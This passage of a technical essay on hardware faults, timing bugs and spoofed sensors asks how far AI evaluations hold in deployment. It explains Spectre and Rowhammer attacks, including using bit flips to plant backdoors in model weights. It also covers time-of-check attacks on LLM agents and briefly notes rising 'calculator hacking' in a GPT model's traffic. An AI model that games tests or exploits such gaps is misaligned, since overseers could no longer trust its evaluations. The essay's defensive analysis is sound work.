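A single faulty machine can also be hard to recognise among software bugs. Bronson, in *Core dump epidemiology*, describes crashes in a service that finds data for ChatGPT. OpenAI's engineers at first ruled out hardware because the crashes came from several regions and types of machine. After ChatGPT wrote a script to classify a year of crash records, the engineers found two causes, an 18-year-old software bug and one physical machine with a faulty processor. Several weeks of stress tests did not reproduce the hardware fault, but the crashes it caused stopped when OpenAI removed the machine.

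### Solar radiation and the A320

Radiation can disturb a chip that has no defect, because a charged particle passing through a memory cell can flip its bit. On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the A320 family's flight controls depend on. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 jets were potentially affected.

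The warning followed an incident on 30 October, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes the airline's fault report, which identified one of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs). These computers control surfaces on the tail and wings. According to AeroInside, the NTSB's preliminary report of 29 January 2026 lists 22 minor injuries and an altitude loss of about 100 feet in smooth air.

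EASA, the European aviation safety agency, ordered airlines to install "serviceable" ELACs. The worst case it identified was an uncommanded elevator movement, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. Airbus offered protection through software, hardware or both. By the following Monday, airlines had fewer than 100 aircraft left to modify, Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* reports.

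It is less certain that radiation caused the JetBlue incident. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators based on preliminary US data, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switch between ELACs. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus cite the switch as evidence against the radiation theory, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Both explanations could be true, because corrupted data could have triggered the switch.

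A backup computer is well suited to radiation faults because a particle normally disturbs one computer at a time, unlike the overflow that stopped both of Ariane 5's units. But the backup also has to take over without causing any unintended movement of the aircraft.

### Secrets left in the cache

In January 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that work on processors that produce the results the instruction set specifies. Both use speculative execution. Reading main memory is slow, so a processor that is waiting for a value predicts which way the program will branch and continues on that basis. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and restores the registers, but it doesn't restore the cache.

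Spectre can exploit code like this:

```
if (x < length) y = B[4096 * A[x]];
```

The check is meant to stop anyone from reading past the end of the array A. The attacker first supplies many valid values of x, so that the processor predicts that the check will succeed, and then supplies one that points to a secret byte beyond the end. Suppose the secret byte is 83. Before the check finishes, the processor reads that byte and loads position 4096 × 83 of B into the cache. When the check fails, the processor discards y, but the loaded data stays in the cache. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker can also read B and times a read at each of the 256 possible positions. The read at position 4096 × 83 is the fastest, so the attacker learns that the secret byte is 83.

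Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory in a similar way. The affected processors, mostly Intel's, used the forbidden data speculatively before they acted on the failed permission check.

The verified kernel seL4 has a proof that programs can't learn each other's data except through permitted channels. Such a proof compares two runs that differ only in the secret and shows that the attacker's registers and memory are the same in both. A Spectre attack doesn't contradict this, because the attacker learns the secret from how long a read takes, and seL4's proof explicitly leaves out timing. Kyber's compiled code also leaked through timing, but a reviewer could have found its secret-dependent branch in the machine code. Spectre's leak comes from instructions that should never run according to the program's logic.

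Operating systems now keep most of their memory out of reach while ordinary programs run, which blocks Meltdown. Programmers can block some forms of Spectre with instructions that hold back speculation. A proof that covered Spectre would need a contract that also limits what a processor may reveal through its cache.

### Flipping a bit without writing to it

Rowhammer breaks the contract itself, because it changes memory that no instruction wrote to. Main memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and activating one row slightly drains the cells in nearby rows. The memory normally refreshes the charge every few hundredths of a second. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip, even if that row holds another user's data. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that the number of activations needed has fallen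 from 139,000 in DDR3, an older type of memory, to 4,800 in LPDDR4.

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. The card's memory appears to have a defence that tracks frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The defence seems to track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of a memory chip), and the researchers got past it by hammering more rows than that. They found eight bits they could flip across four banks, after about 30 hours on each bank. The same method found none on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory, or on an RTX 3080.

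The researchers then used these flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The damage depended on which bit of a weight flipped. The top bit of the exponent is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16:

0.01 × 65,536 ≈ 655

One such flip in a single weight reduced average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among the 1,000 possible labels. The attacker can't choose the exact weight, but about eight attempts at different positions were enough. Two other flips, both in the fraction, changed a weight by at most about 6% and barely affected accuracy.

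### Does error correction help?

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data. On these cards it can correct one flipped bit and detect two, probably within each 16-byte block. It would have stopped GPUHammer, but on the A6000 it is off by default. Turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and took about 6.5% of the memory.

A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated this protection. Earlier attacks activated the target's neighbours only as often as the decoy rows, which divert the memory's defence. GPUThor activates the neighbours far more often, in a cycle of six short intervals. The first five mix repeated activations of the neighbours with decoys, and the last contains only decoys. With error correction off, the attack caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

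With so many flips, several sometimes land in one protected block. On an A6000 with error correction on, GPUThor caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. Three flips in a block can also cause the error correction to change the data to a different wrong value without reporting an error. Even when the card detects a double error, it takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, and a program can use the corrupted data in that time. Lin and colleagues used these weaknesses to gain privileges the attacker should not have.

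All four cards are workstation models from the Ampere generation, so the results are weak evidence about newer data-centre GPUs. Those use different types of memory and often have further error correction inside the memory chips.

### Training language models on defective machines

Defective hardware produces faults at random, without an attacker choosing them. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same models on these and on healthy machines. The software was fully deterministic, so any difference in the results came from the hardware.

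The faults changed the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, by at most 5.1% at any single step. Over many steps the weights drifted from those of the healthy run, but the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed nearly identical, so an engineer watching only the loss would not have noticed the faults.

The researchers also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on sets of multiple-choice questions. On MathQA, the model from the healthy machine scored 37.2%. Most models from affected machines scored within three points of this, although typically more than a third of their answers were different. Most of these faults therefore had no more effect than ordinary randomness in training, since shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed even more answers, 57%.

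One machine was an exception. Its loss jumped near the end of training for another test, CosmosQA, and the resulting model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the healthy one. On other machines, similar jumps came earlier and training recovered.

Faults of this kind also interrupt large training runs. Ma and colleagues cite six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training at Meta and an estimate by Google of one event every week or two during Gemini training. Both figures can include only faults that somebody noticed.

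*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that recalculating a suspicious training step can limit the damage from silent data corruption in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. But it is hard to know which steps are suspicious. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector on two small language models. It caught about 78% to 86% of injected faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers, but only 41% to 43% of those that corrupted ten.

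### Could a fault change conduct but not competence?

A random fault probably wouldn't do this often. In GPUHammer, a bit flip either destroyed the classifier or made almost no difference, and a developer would quickly notice a destroyed model. The models that Ma and colleagues trained on defective machines are more worrying, because they kept their scores while their answers changed. But the experiment used multiple-choice questions and did not measure whether the models refused harmful requests or told the truth, so it is only indirect evidence about conduct.

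A deliberate attack is more plausible. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite earlier work in which attackers used bit flips to plant backdoors in neural networks. Ordinary competence tests would probably miss such a backdoor because they don't contain its trigger.

The attacker needs particular bits to flip, though. GPUThor's rate on the A6000 was about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, or one bit in 75,000, so any given bit of a weight will seldom be in a vulnerable location. An attacker can sometimes move the victim's data until it is, but a backdoor that needs several exact flips is much harder to plant than a single destructive flip. Error correction makes it harder still. It may be more practical to use Rowhammer to take control of the whole machine, as GPUThor did, and then rewrite the weights or the harness directly.

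### When the evaluated chips are not the serving chips

Suppose a developer evaluates a model on healthy GPUs and serves it from a large fleet in which one GPU in a thousand is defective, the rate Meta gave for devices in general. If each copy of the model runs on eight GPUs, the share of copies with at least one defective GPU is

1 − 0.999^8 ≈ 0.8%

Most of these copies would still answer normally most of the time. But the developer is using evidence from one set of chips to support a claim about another, and assumes that both follow the same instruction set. A fingerprint of the weights file doesn't check the arithmetic or the copy of the weights in the GPU's memory.

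The engineering remedy for defective chips also applies directly here. A developer can regularly run a fixed set of prompts on every server, compare the results bit for bit with those from a healthy machine of the same type, and withdraw any server whose results differ. This requires deterministic kernels, and the prompts should resemble real traffic, since ByteDance's generic tests missed most faults. Recomputing the fingerprint from the weights in GPU memory would also reveal flipped bits there.

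On GPUs that several customers share, the analogous defense against Rowhammer is only partial, now that error correction has failed on one card. Keeping strangers' programs off the GPU removes the easiest route of attack, but an attacker who can already run code there may still gain control.

Faults during training don't cause the gap, because the developer evaluates the finished weights, including any damage. A design error like the Pentium's doesn't cause it either if the same type of chip runs both the evaluation and the service. Spectre could expose a model's weights or its users' conversations, but it doesn't change the model's answers.

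## From steps in a program to events in time

A processor can carry out every instruction correctly and still finish too late. Most correctness proofs treat a run as a sequence of states, which gives the order of events but not the time between them. A proof that a program eventually returns a result holds whether that takes a millisecond or a week.

Even the order of steps is hard to establish when several tasks share a computer. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a proof about one task running alone does not cover what the other does between its steps. Many proofs also ignore how long the system has been switched on, the factor that mattered for the Patriot's clock.

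### Mars Pathfinder's resets

After the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed in July 1997, its computer began to reset itself. In *What really happened on Mars?*, Reeves (1997), the engineer who led the software team, explains why.

Pathfinder had one processor, which always ran the highest-priority task that was ready. Some tasks shared a lock that protected a list inside the operating system, and only one task could hold the lock at a time. The failure involved a high-priority task that distributed data from the instruments, a low-priority task that handled weather readings, and several medium-priority tasks.

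| Task | First | Next | Then | At the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: data distribution | Asleep | Asleep | Wakes and needs the lock | Still waiting |
| Medium: several others | Asleep | Running | Interrupted briefly | Running |
| Low: weather | Takes the lock | Paused, holding the lock | Paused, holding the lock | Paused, holding the lock |

The medium-priority tasks never used the lock, but they still delayed the distribution task. They kept the weather task off the processor, so the weather task couldn't release the lock. Engineers call this priority inversion. Another task checked eight times a second whether the distribution task had finished, and if it hadn't, the computer reset. A reset didn't lose any collected data, but it postponed the rest of the day's work until the next day.

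The lock itself worked, since two tasks never used the list at once. Let c be the processor time the weather task still needs before it releases the lock, and M the time the medium-priority tasks take in the meantime. The distribution task waits for

c + M

Nothing in the lock's design limits M. If c is 1 millisecond and M is 100 milliseconds, the wait takes up most of the 125-millisecond cycle. Priority inheritance fixes this by giving the weather task the priority of whichever task is waiting for its lock, so the medium-priority tasks can't interrupt it and the wait falls to c.

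The operating system already had this option, but its supplier, Wind River, had left it off by default to save time. Pathfinder's team could not easily turn it on for just one lock, so they turned it on for every lock of that type. Wind River concluded that this was safe as long as only one task waited for any given channel, which was true on Pathfinder. The team tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

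Before launch, the team had tested only the data rates they considered the best case. The rates from the surface were higher, and the fault appeared only when the weather task was collecting data and the medium-priority tasks were busy. The team had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it. They gave it a low priority because they knew the spacecraft would recover by resetting. After the failures on Mars, they repeated the activities in the laboratory with a tool that recorded what each task did. Reeves reports in *Priority Inversion* that they reproduced the fault, diagnosed it and identified the likely fix in less than 18 hours.

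### How long can a task take?

Priority inheritance limits the wait to c, but engineers still need to know how large c can be. The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a task is the longest it can take on a given processor. They can measure many runs, which may miss the slowest one, or calculate an upper bound from the program and a model of the processor:

longest measured time ≤ WCET ≤ calculated bound

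If a task's longest measured time is 8 milliseconds and its upper bound is 12, neither number shows whether the task can miss a 10-millisecond deadline. Only the bound can support a guarantee, but *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, a survey by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, found that most of industry relied on measurement at the time.

On early processors, engineers could look up the time for each instruction in the manual and add the times along the slowest path. On modern ones, the time for a single instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on what the processor did before and what its cache holds. A slow step can also make the whole task faster, so assuming the slowest outcome at every step may not give the slowest total. Wilhelm's survey gives an example from the Motorola ColdFire 5307. If an instruction is already in the cache, the processor has time to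 fetch more instructions from a wrongly predicted branch, and these displace others that it will need. Reloading those can take longer than fetching the first instruction from main memory would have. An analysis therefore has to follow both possibilities at each such point, and the number of cases can become very large.

Several cores on one chip make this harder, because they compete for shared memory. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) models a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with four cores. Each core has a private cache, but everything in it must also be in a larger shared cache. When one core pushes data out of the shared cache, another core can lose the same data from its private cache. A task's WCET therefore depends on unrelated programs running on other cores.

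Khelassi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict such slowdowns with 72% accuracy. Its predictions help engineers find the code that slows down most, but they don't bound the slowdown. They also propose preventing tasks that slow each other badly from running at the same time, which leaves engineers less interference to bound. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) improves the analysis instead, reducing the estimated interference in the shared cache by 52% on average, though the estimates of the whole WCET fall by only 9%.

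### The Boeing 787's 248-day limit

A program can meet every deadline for months and then fail because it has been running too long. The Boeing 787 has a control unit for each of its four main generators. According to an FAA directive in the Federal Register (2015), a software counter in each unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If all four units had started together, they would all fail at once and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight.

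The directive does not state what the counter measured. A signed 32-bit count of hundredths of a second would fit, because it overflows after

2^31 / 100 = 21,474,836 seconds ≈ 248.6 days

As on Ariane 5, the backups ran the same software and would have reached the same limit at the same moment.

Boeing found the fault in laboratory tests. Ordinary operation might never have revealed it, however many aircraft were flying. Every unit would fail on day 249, when its counter reached its limit. But suppose 1,000 units each run for 100 days without failing, which is 100,000 unit-days. By the 3/n rule, the chance of failure on any one day would be at most about 0.003%, and the chance of failure within 249 days at most about 0.7%. That estimate is wrong because it assumes the chance of failure is the same every day. Engineers can test for this kind of fault without waiting by starting the counter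 just below its limit.

The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days, less than half the limit. It estimated that each shutdown would take one hour of work and cost $85. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this order with a requirement to install corrected software.

### Eight seconds on the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the software fault behind two deaths in Tyler, Texas.

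The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment uses a much stronger electron beam, which the machine converts into X-rays before it reaches the patient. One task in the software set the strength of the beam and the magnets that guide it, while another turned a table that placed the right equipment in the beam's path. The accidents happened in this order:

1. The operator types "x" for X-rays by mistake and moves the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The software records that data entry is complete.
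2. The first task loads the settings for X-rays and begins to set the magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. The operator notices the mistake, moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" for electrons and returns to the bottom, all within the eight seconds.
4. The second task reads the new choice and puts the table in the position for electrons.
5. The first task misses the change, because it checks for edits only while it sets the first magnet. It keeps the settings for X-rays.
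6. The screen shows "beam ready", and the operator turns on the beam.

The first patient's prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations indicated that he may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, about 90 to 140 times as much, in less than a second. The machine displayed an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to continue and gave him another dose.

The fault occurred only when the operator corrected an entry quickly. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients with the machine in two years, and the operator had become fast at making corrections. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the first accident and could not reproduce the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and found that typing speed was the cause, but Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce it. AECL's quality assurance manager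 had told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Many of those hours could have passed without anyone making the correction fast enough to trigger the fault.

An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same bug but had separate circuits that stopped the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, students who edited their entries in unusual ways blew its fuses, sometimes three times a week, without endangering patients. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25. AECL also left software errors out of its safety analysis and, as Leveson and Turner report, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10^−9 without justifying the figure.

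AECL corrected the software so that it checked for edits until all the magnets were set and detected when the cursor had left the bottom line. AECL also added hardware safeguards, probably the more important change. Leveson and Turner consider the particular bug less important than the decision to rely on software for safety, because almost any complex program can behave unexpectedly.

### Agents that act on an old check

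AI agents have a similar problem when they check something and then act on it later. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file, judges it safe and installs it. If an attacker replaces the file between the check and the installation, the agent installs something it never checked. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built the first benchmark for such faults in language-model agents. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, banking, travel and messaging tools. They kept the 66 ordinary tasks that need at least two tool calls, and judged by hand that 56 of them were open to the fault because one call read something and a later call relied on it not having changed. The 56 tasks are opportunities for attack, not successful attacks.

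They tested three defences, using GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Watching for risky pairs of tool calls | Detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans |
| Fusing the check and the action into one tool | The gap between them fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks |

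With all three in place, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is about three runs, which could easily be chance. The shorter gap is the clearer result. If a file changes at random once an hour on average, a gap that is 95% shorter is about 95% less likely to contain a change. This helps less against an attacker who can retry until one attempt succeeds.

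Web browsing makes the fault harder to avoid. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes three kinds of change that can happen after an agent reads a page and before it clicks. A button can move, so that the click lands on something else. A price can rise above the user's limit while the "confirm" button stays the same. An offer or a session can expire while the page looks much the same. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that *Atomicity for Agents* found the fault common and exploitable across ten open-source browser agents. The survey counts only two papers on the subject, so there is little evidence yet about how often the fault causes harm in ordinary use.

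### Old test results and long sessions

Evidence about an AI system can also go out of date while the system's name stays the same. In OpenAI's traffic, calculator hacking was about three times as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2. Developers can also change the instructions without changing the weights, as Anthropic did when it added a length limit to Claude Code. If a popular harness has two releases a day, a week-long evaluation ends 14 releases after the version it tested.

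Short tests are also weak evidence about long sessions. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test sessions of ten steps each without a harmful action. If every step carries the same independent risk, the 30,000 clean steps put that risk at no more than about 0.01%. In a session of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action could still be as high as

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

If the risk grows as the session goes on, the tests don't bound the risk of later steps, just as 100-day runs don't bound the risk on day 249. The Claude Code bug that appeared only after an idle hour is a real example, since no uninterrupted test could have triggered it.

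It is less clear how often behaviour gets worse simply because a conversation is long. Simulating several turns did little to improve OpenAI's forecasts in preliminary tests, but coding agents can work for far longer than that without a person reading each step.

### Applying the timing remedies to AI

For an agent that relies on an old check, the answer to the first of the three questions is yes. Developers often test agents in simulated workplaces where only the agent changes anything, then make claims about workplaces where other people also work. The answer to the second question is also yes if the agent doesn't check again before it acts.

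The engineering remedy applies directly when the service can check and act in one indivisible operation, such as "pay this invoice only if the total is still 40 euros". Ordinary websites rarely offer agents such operations, so the remedy only partly carries over to them. Developers can still test whether an agent notices changes by altering files and pages between its steps. The separate circuits on the Therac-20 also have a direct counterpart in a spending limit that the bank enforces whatever the agent decides.

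When a system's version changes, the evidence is about the old version but the claim is about the new one, and often only the shared name connects them. The analogue is direct for a developer who controls the whole system, because they can keep the tested version in service until the next one passes the same tests. It is only partial for customers, who may be unable to stop a provider from changing the model or its instructions.

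Long sessions also meet the first two conditions when developers test short sessions and assume the results hold for long ones. A developer can copy the FAA's 120-day rule and end each session before it exceeds the longest length tested. But switching off a 787 resets the counter, while an agent usually needs notes from its last session to continue its work. Any mistake in those notes survives the restart. This analogue is also partial because the FAA knew the exact limit, and nobody can calculate one for a language model.

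## From the physical world to what the system receives

A computer can calculate correctly and on time but still act on a false reading. A proof about a controller starts from the reading the software receives and assumes that this reading matches a physical quantity, such as an aircraft's height.

Let x be the true value of a quantity, y the reading, and u(y) the command the controller gives in response. Engineers typically prove a statement of this form:

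if |y − x| ≤ δ, then u(y) is safe when the true value is x

Here δ is the largest error they allow for. If the reading is off by more than δ, the command may be right for a situation the aircraft isn't in. Pushing the nose down can save an aircraft that is about to stall, but it is dangerous in normal flight. In the 737 MAX crashes, software pushed the nose down because an angle-of-attack sensor gave false readings.

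### How sound becomes acceleration

An accelerometer, the motion sensor in phones, cars and some medical devices, contains a tiny weight on springs. When the device accelerates, the weight shifts. If the springs have stiffness k and the weight has mass m, a shift of d corresponds to an acceleration of size

a = kd/m

A transducer turns the weight's shift into a voltage, an amplifier enlarges the voltage, a filter removes changes too fast to be real motion, and a converter measures the result at regular intervals and outputs numbers that software can use. The sensor infers acceleration from the weight's movement, so anything else that moves the weight also registers as acceleration.

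Sound can move the weight inside an accelerometer. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues played tones at the frequency where the weight vibrates most easily, about 2,900 cycles per second in one model. The sensor's filter should remove such a fast vibration, but they found two weaknesses that let a false reading through.

The first weakness is a filter that lets some of the vibration through. Suppose the converter takes 1,000 measurements a second. The vibration completes 2.9 cycles between measurements, which gives the same readings as moving back a tenth of a cycle. The software therefore registers a slow vibration of 100 cycles per second, an effect called aliasing. The second weakness is an amplifier that can't handle such a strong signal. It cuts off the wave more on one side than the other, which leaves a constant offset. The filter lets the offset through because it doesn't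 change, and the software registers steady acceleration.

Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. Sound could produce false fluctuating readings in 75% of them and false steady readings in 65%. They also made a Fitbit count 3,000 false steps an hour, and steered a toy car by playing a music file on the phone that controlled it. The test speaker was only about 10 centimetres from the sensor, so the percentages don't measure how easily someone could exploit the weakness from across a room.

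Software can remove the fluctuating error by taking two measurements half a cycle apart and averaging them, because

cos θ + cos(θ + π) = 0

This doesn't remove a steady offset, which the amplifier creates before the converter measures anything. Better filters and amplifiers would prevent both errors, but only in new sensors.

### Qantas flight 72

False readings can occur without an attacker. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet suddenly pitched down, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport safety investigators, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

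The aircraft had three units that supplied flight data, including the angle of attack. Two minutes before the dive, one of them began to send occasional wildly wrong values, or spikes. It had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, and it marked the air data as valid. The other two units worked normally.

A common way to handle three readings is to use the middle one, since a single false value can never be in the middle when the other two agree. The A330 did this for most quantities but not for the angle of attack, and for a sensible reason. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, the two on the right could both be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. The flight computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with extra checks against false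 values. ATSB explains how the spikes got past these checks:

1. A spike from unit 1 differs too much from the middle of the three readings. The computer ignores the current readings and keeps using the last good value, 2.3 degrees, for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ends in less than a second. A longer one would have made the computer reject the unit for the rest of the flight.
3. The 1.2 seconds end, and the computer accepts the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third or limiting how fast the value can change.
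4. A second spike is present at that moment. The computer averages 50.6 and 2.3 degrees and gets about 26.
5. Two protections against too high an angle of attack respond together and move the elevators by 10 degrees, which pushes the nose down.

For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls could not affect the aircraft's pitch. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

The middle reading would have stayed close to 2.3 degrees throughout, but using it would not have been a better design because it would have left the aircraft exposed to the sideways-flight error. Airbus had also recognised that two sensors giving similar false values could outvote the correct one, and had judged this "extremely improbable". Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all missed the case of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

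The ATSB knew of only three occurrences of the data fault in 128 million hours of unit operation, and of no other dive from this cause in 28 million flight hours. The flaw was therefore within the limit that certification rules allow for an effect of this severity. Investigators never established what triggered the fault, though a particle strike was possible. Airbus could still redesign the calculation so that such spikes would not cause another dive.

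### How a false satellite signal captures a receiver

Navigation satellites, such as those of GPS, continually broadcast the time and their positions. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive:

distance = speed of light × travel time

With signals from four satellites, a satellite navigation receiver can calculate its position in three dimensions and correct its own clock. An error of one millionth of a second in a signal's measured travel time changes the calculated distance to that satellite by about 300 metres.

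The signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft. A receiver finds them by searching the radio noise for each satellite's code. The codes for civil use are public, and most civil receivers can't check who sent the signal. If a transmitter sends the same codes more strongly, the receiver may follow those instead. It then calculates correctly, but from false travel times. This is called spoofing. Jamming drowns out the real signals, so the receiver can't calculate a position.

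Jamming is usually obvious to pilots, but spoofing sometimes produces no warning in the cockpit, according to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). The false position can spread to other equipment, triggering a false "pull up" alarm from the terrain warning system or making the aircraft broadcast the wrong position. A false time can disrupt data links with air traffic control.

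### Nearly a third of monitored flights

The most detailed recent figures come from software that Boeing installed on 777 and 787 aircraft to record GPS problems. *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026) reports problems on 90,532 of 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025, or about 30%. Most affected flights lost the signal, while 19% had position errors and 9% had errors in the date or time. The 777s and 787s are mostly long-haul aircraft, and many fly near conflict zones, so the share for all airline flights is probably lower.

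*Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 31% of affected flights between August 2025 and January 2026 had signal loss, position errors and time errors together. Only 37% of those flights landed with both GPS receivers fully recovered, compared with nearly 81% of flights that had only lost the signal. Spoofing can therefore affect an aircraft long after it has left the area where it occurred.

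Trends are harder to measure. The airline association IATA (2026) says that reports of spoofing rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of jamming by 67%. But in monthly figures from ICAO (2026), the UN's aviation agency, pilot reports amounted to only 2.6% to 8.1% of detected interference, so a change in reporting habits could look like a change in the number of attacks. Aircraft recordings avoid this problem, and in IATA's risk assessment they show losses of GPS rising by 43%, from 39.9 per 1,000 flights in 2023 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These recordings do not yet identify spoofing separately.

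EASA counted roughly 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, about a quarter of them during approach, according to an Aviation Week article summarised in RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The problem has continued, and on 25 November 2026 EASA (2026) listed 43 regions of airspace affected in the previous week, with Ankara first.

### False points in front of a car

Many self-driving cars use lidar, which fires laser pulses and times their reflections. A reflection that returns after 100 billionths of a second came from an object about 15 metres away. Repeating this in many directions gives a cloud of points, which software searches for cars and people. The sensor also accepts laser light from elsewhere if it arrives at the right time. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that this happens because the false light uses the same physical channel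 as a real reflection.

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reproduced an earlier attack of this kind on a Velodyne VLP-16 lidar and tested how the false points affected Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Adding points was not enough, because the software also has to recognise them as an object. The researchers had to arrange the limited number of points so that the system detected an obstacle that wasn't there.

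Later experiments removed much of that limit. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports that the number of false points grew from 10 in the earlier attack to 100 in the 2019 work and then 200. A survey, *Navigating Threats* (2024), describes a device that can add up to 4,200. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable pattern, which makes false points harder to place. The survey reports that these sensors are vulnerable to different attacks, including one that makes real objects disappear from the point cloud. Results from one generation of sensors are therefore weak evidence about the next.

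### When the backup is wrong too

Like Ariane 5's standby unit, backup sensors help only if they fail independently. If each of three sensors does so in a given hour with probability p, the chance that at least two are wrong, so that the middle reading can be false, is about

3p²

If p is one in 100,000, this is three in ten billion. Suppose a single cause, such as ice or a radio transmitter, makes two sensors wrong together once in ten million hours. That is over 300 times as likely as two independent failures, so adding another sensor of the same kind would barely improve safety.

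Spoofing is a shared cause of this type. The differences between the false signals' arrival times determine the position a receiver calculates. A single transmitter sets these differences, so all the receivers it captures calculate nearly the same false position. Two GPS receivers on one aircraft can therefore agree even when both are wrong.

Comparing two different kinds of sensor helps because the same false signal rarely affects both. Inertial navigation calculates position from the aircraft's own movements and needs no radio signal, while a barometer estimates height from air pressure. But the error in an inertial position grows with time, so many aircraft use GPS to correct it. The two sources are then no longer independent, and EASA warns that spoofing can also shift these combined positions. Boeing's monitoring software avoids this by locating each event with an inertial position that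 GPS has not corrected.

An independent source can be useful even if it measures a different quantity. Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) simulated drones under several patterns of spoofing, some of which made the drones crash. Giving the drones a separate source for their heading helped prevent crashes.

Plausibility checks compare a reading with what is physically possible. EASA looks for pairs of reported positions that an aircraft could not have flown between in the time available. *Temporal Consistency Checks* similarly compares each lidar scene with earlier ones, since real cars don't suddenly appear. These checks catch crude errors but not a false value that changes at a believable rate. If a check allows an error of up to 5 metres per second, a false position can drift 18 kilometres in an hour without triggering it.

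Murphy says the cross-checks on Boeing aircraft were "designed for signal failures" and that nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing. A broken sensor's readings usually differ from those of the other sensors, but an attacker can try to make the false signals agree, so reliability figures for random faults don't apply to attacks.

### Text that becomes an instruction

A language model's inputs are text, images and the results of its tools, such as web pages and emails. Some of these can be false, just as a sensor reading can. If a web page lists the wrong price, an agent that relies on it may buy the wrong item while still trying to do what the user asked.

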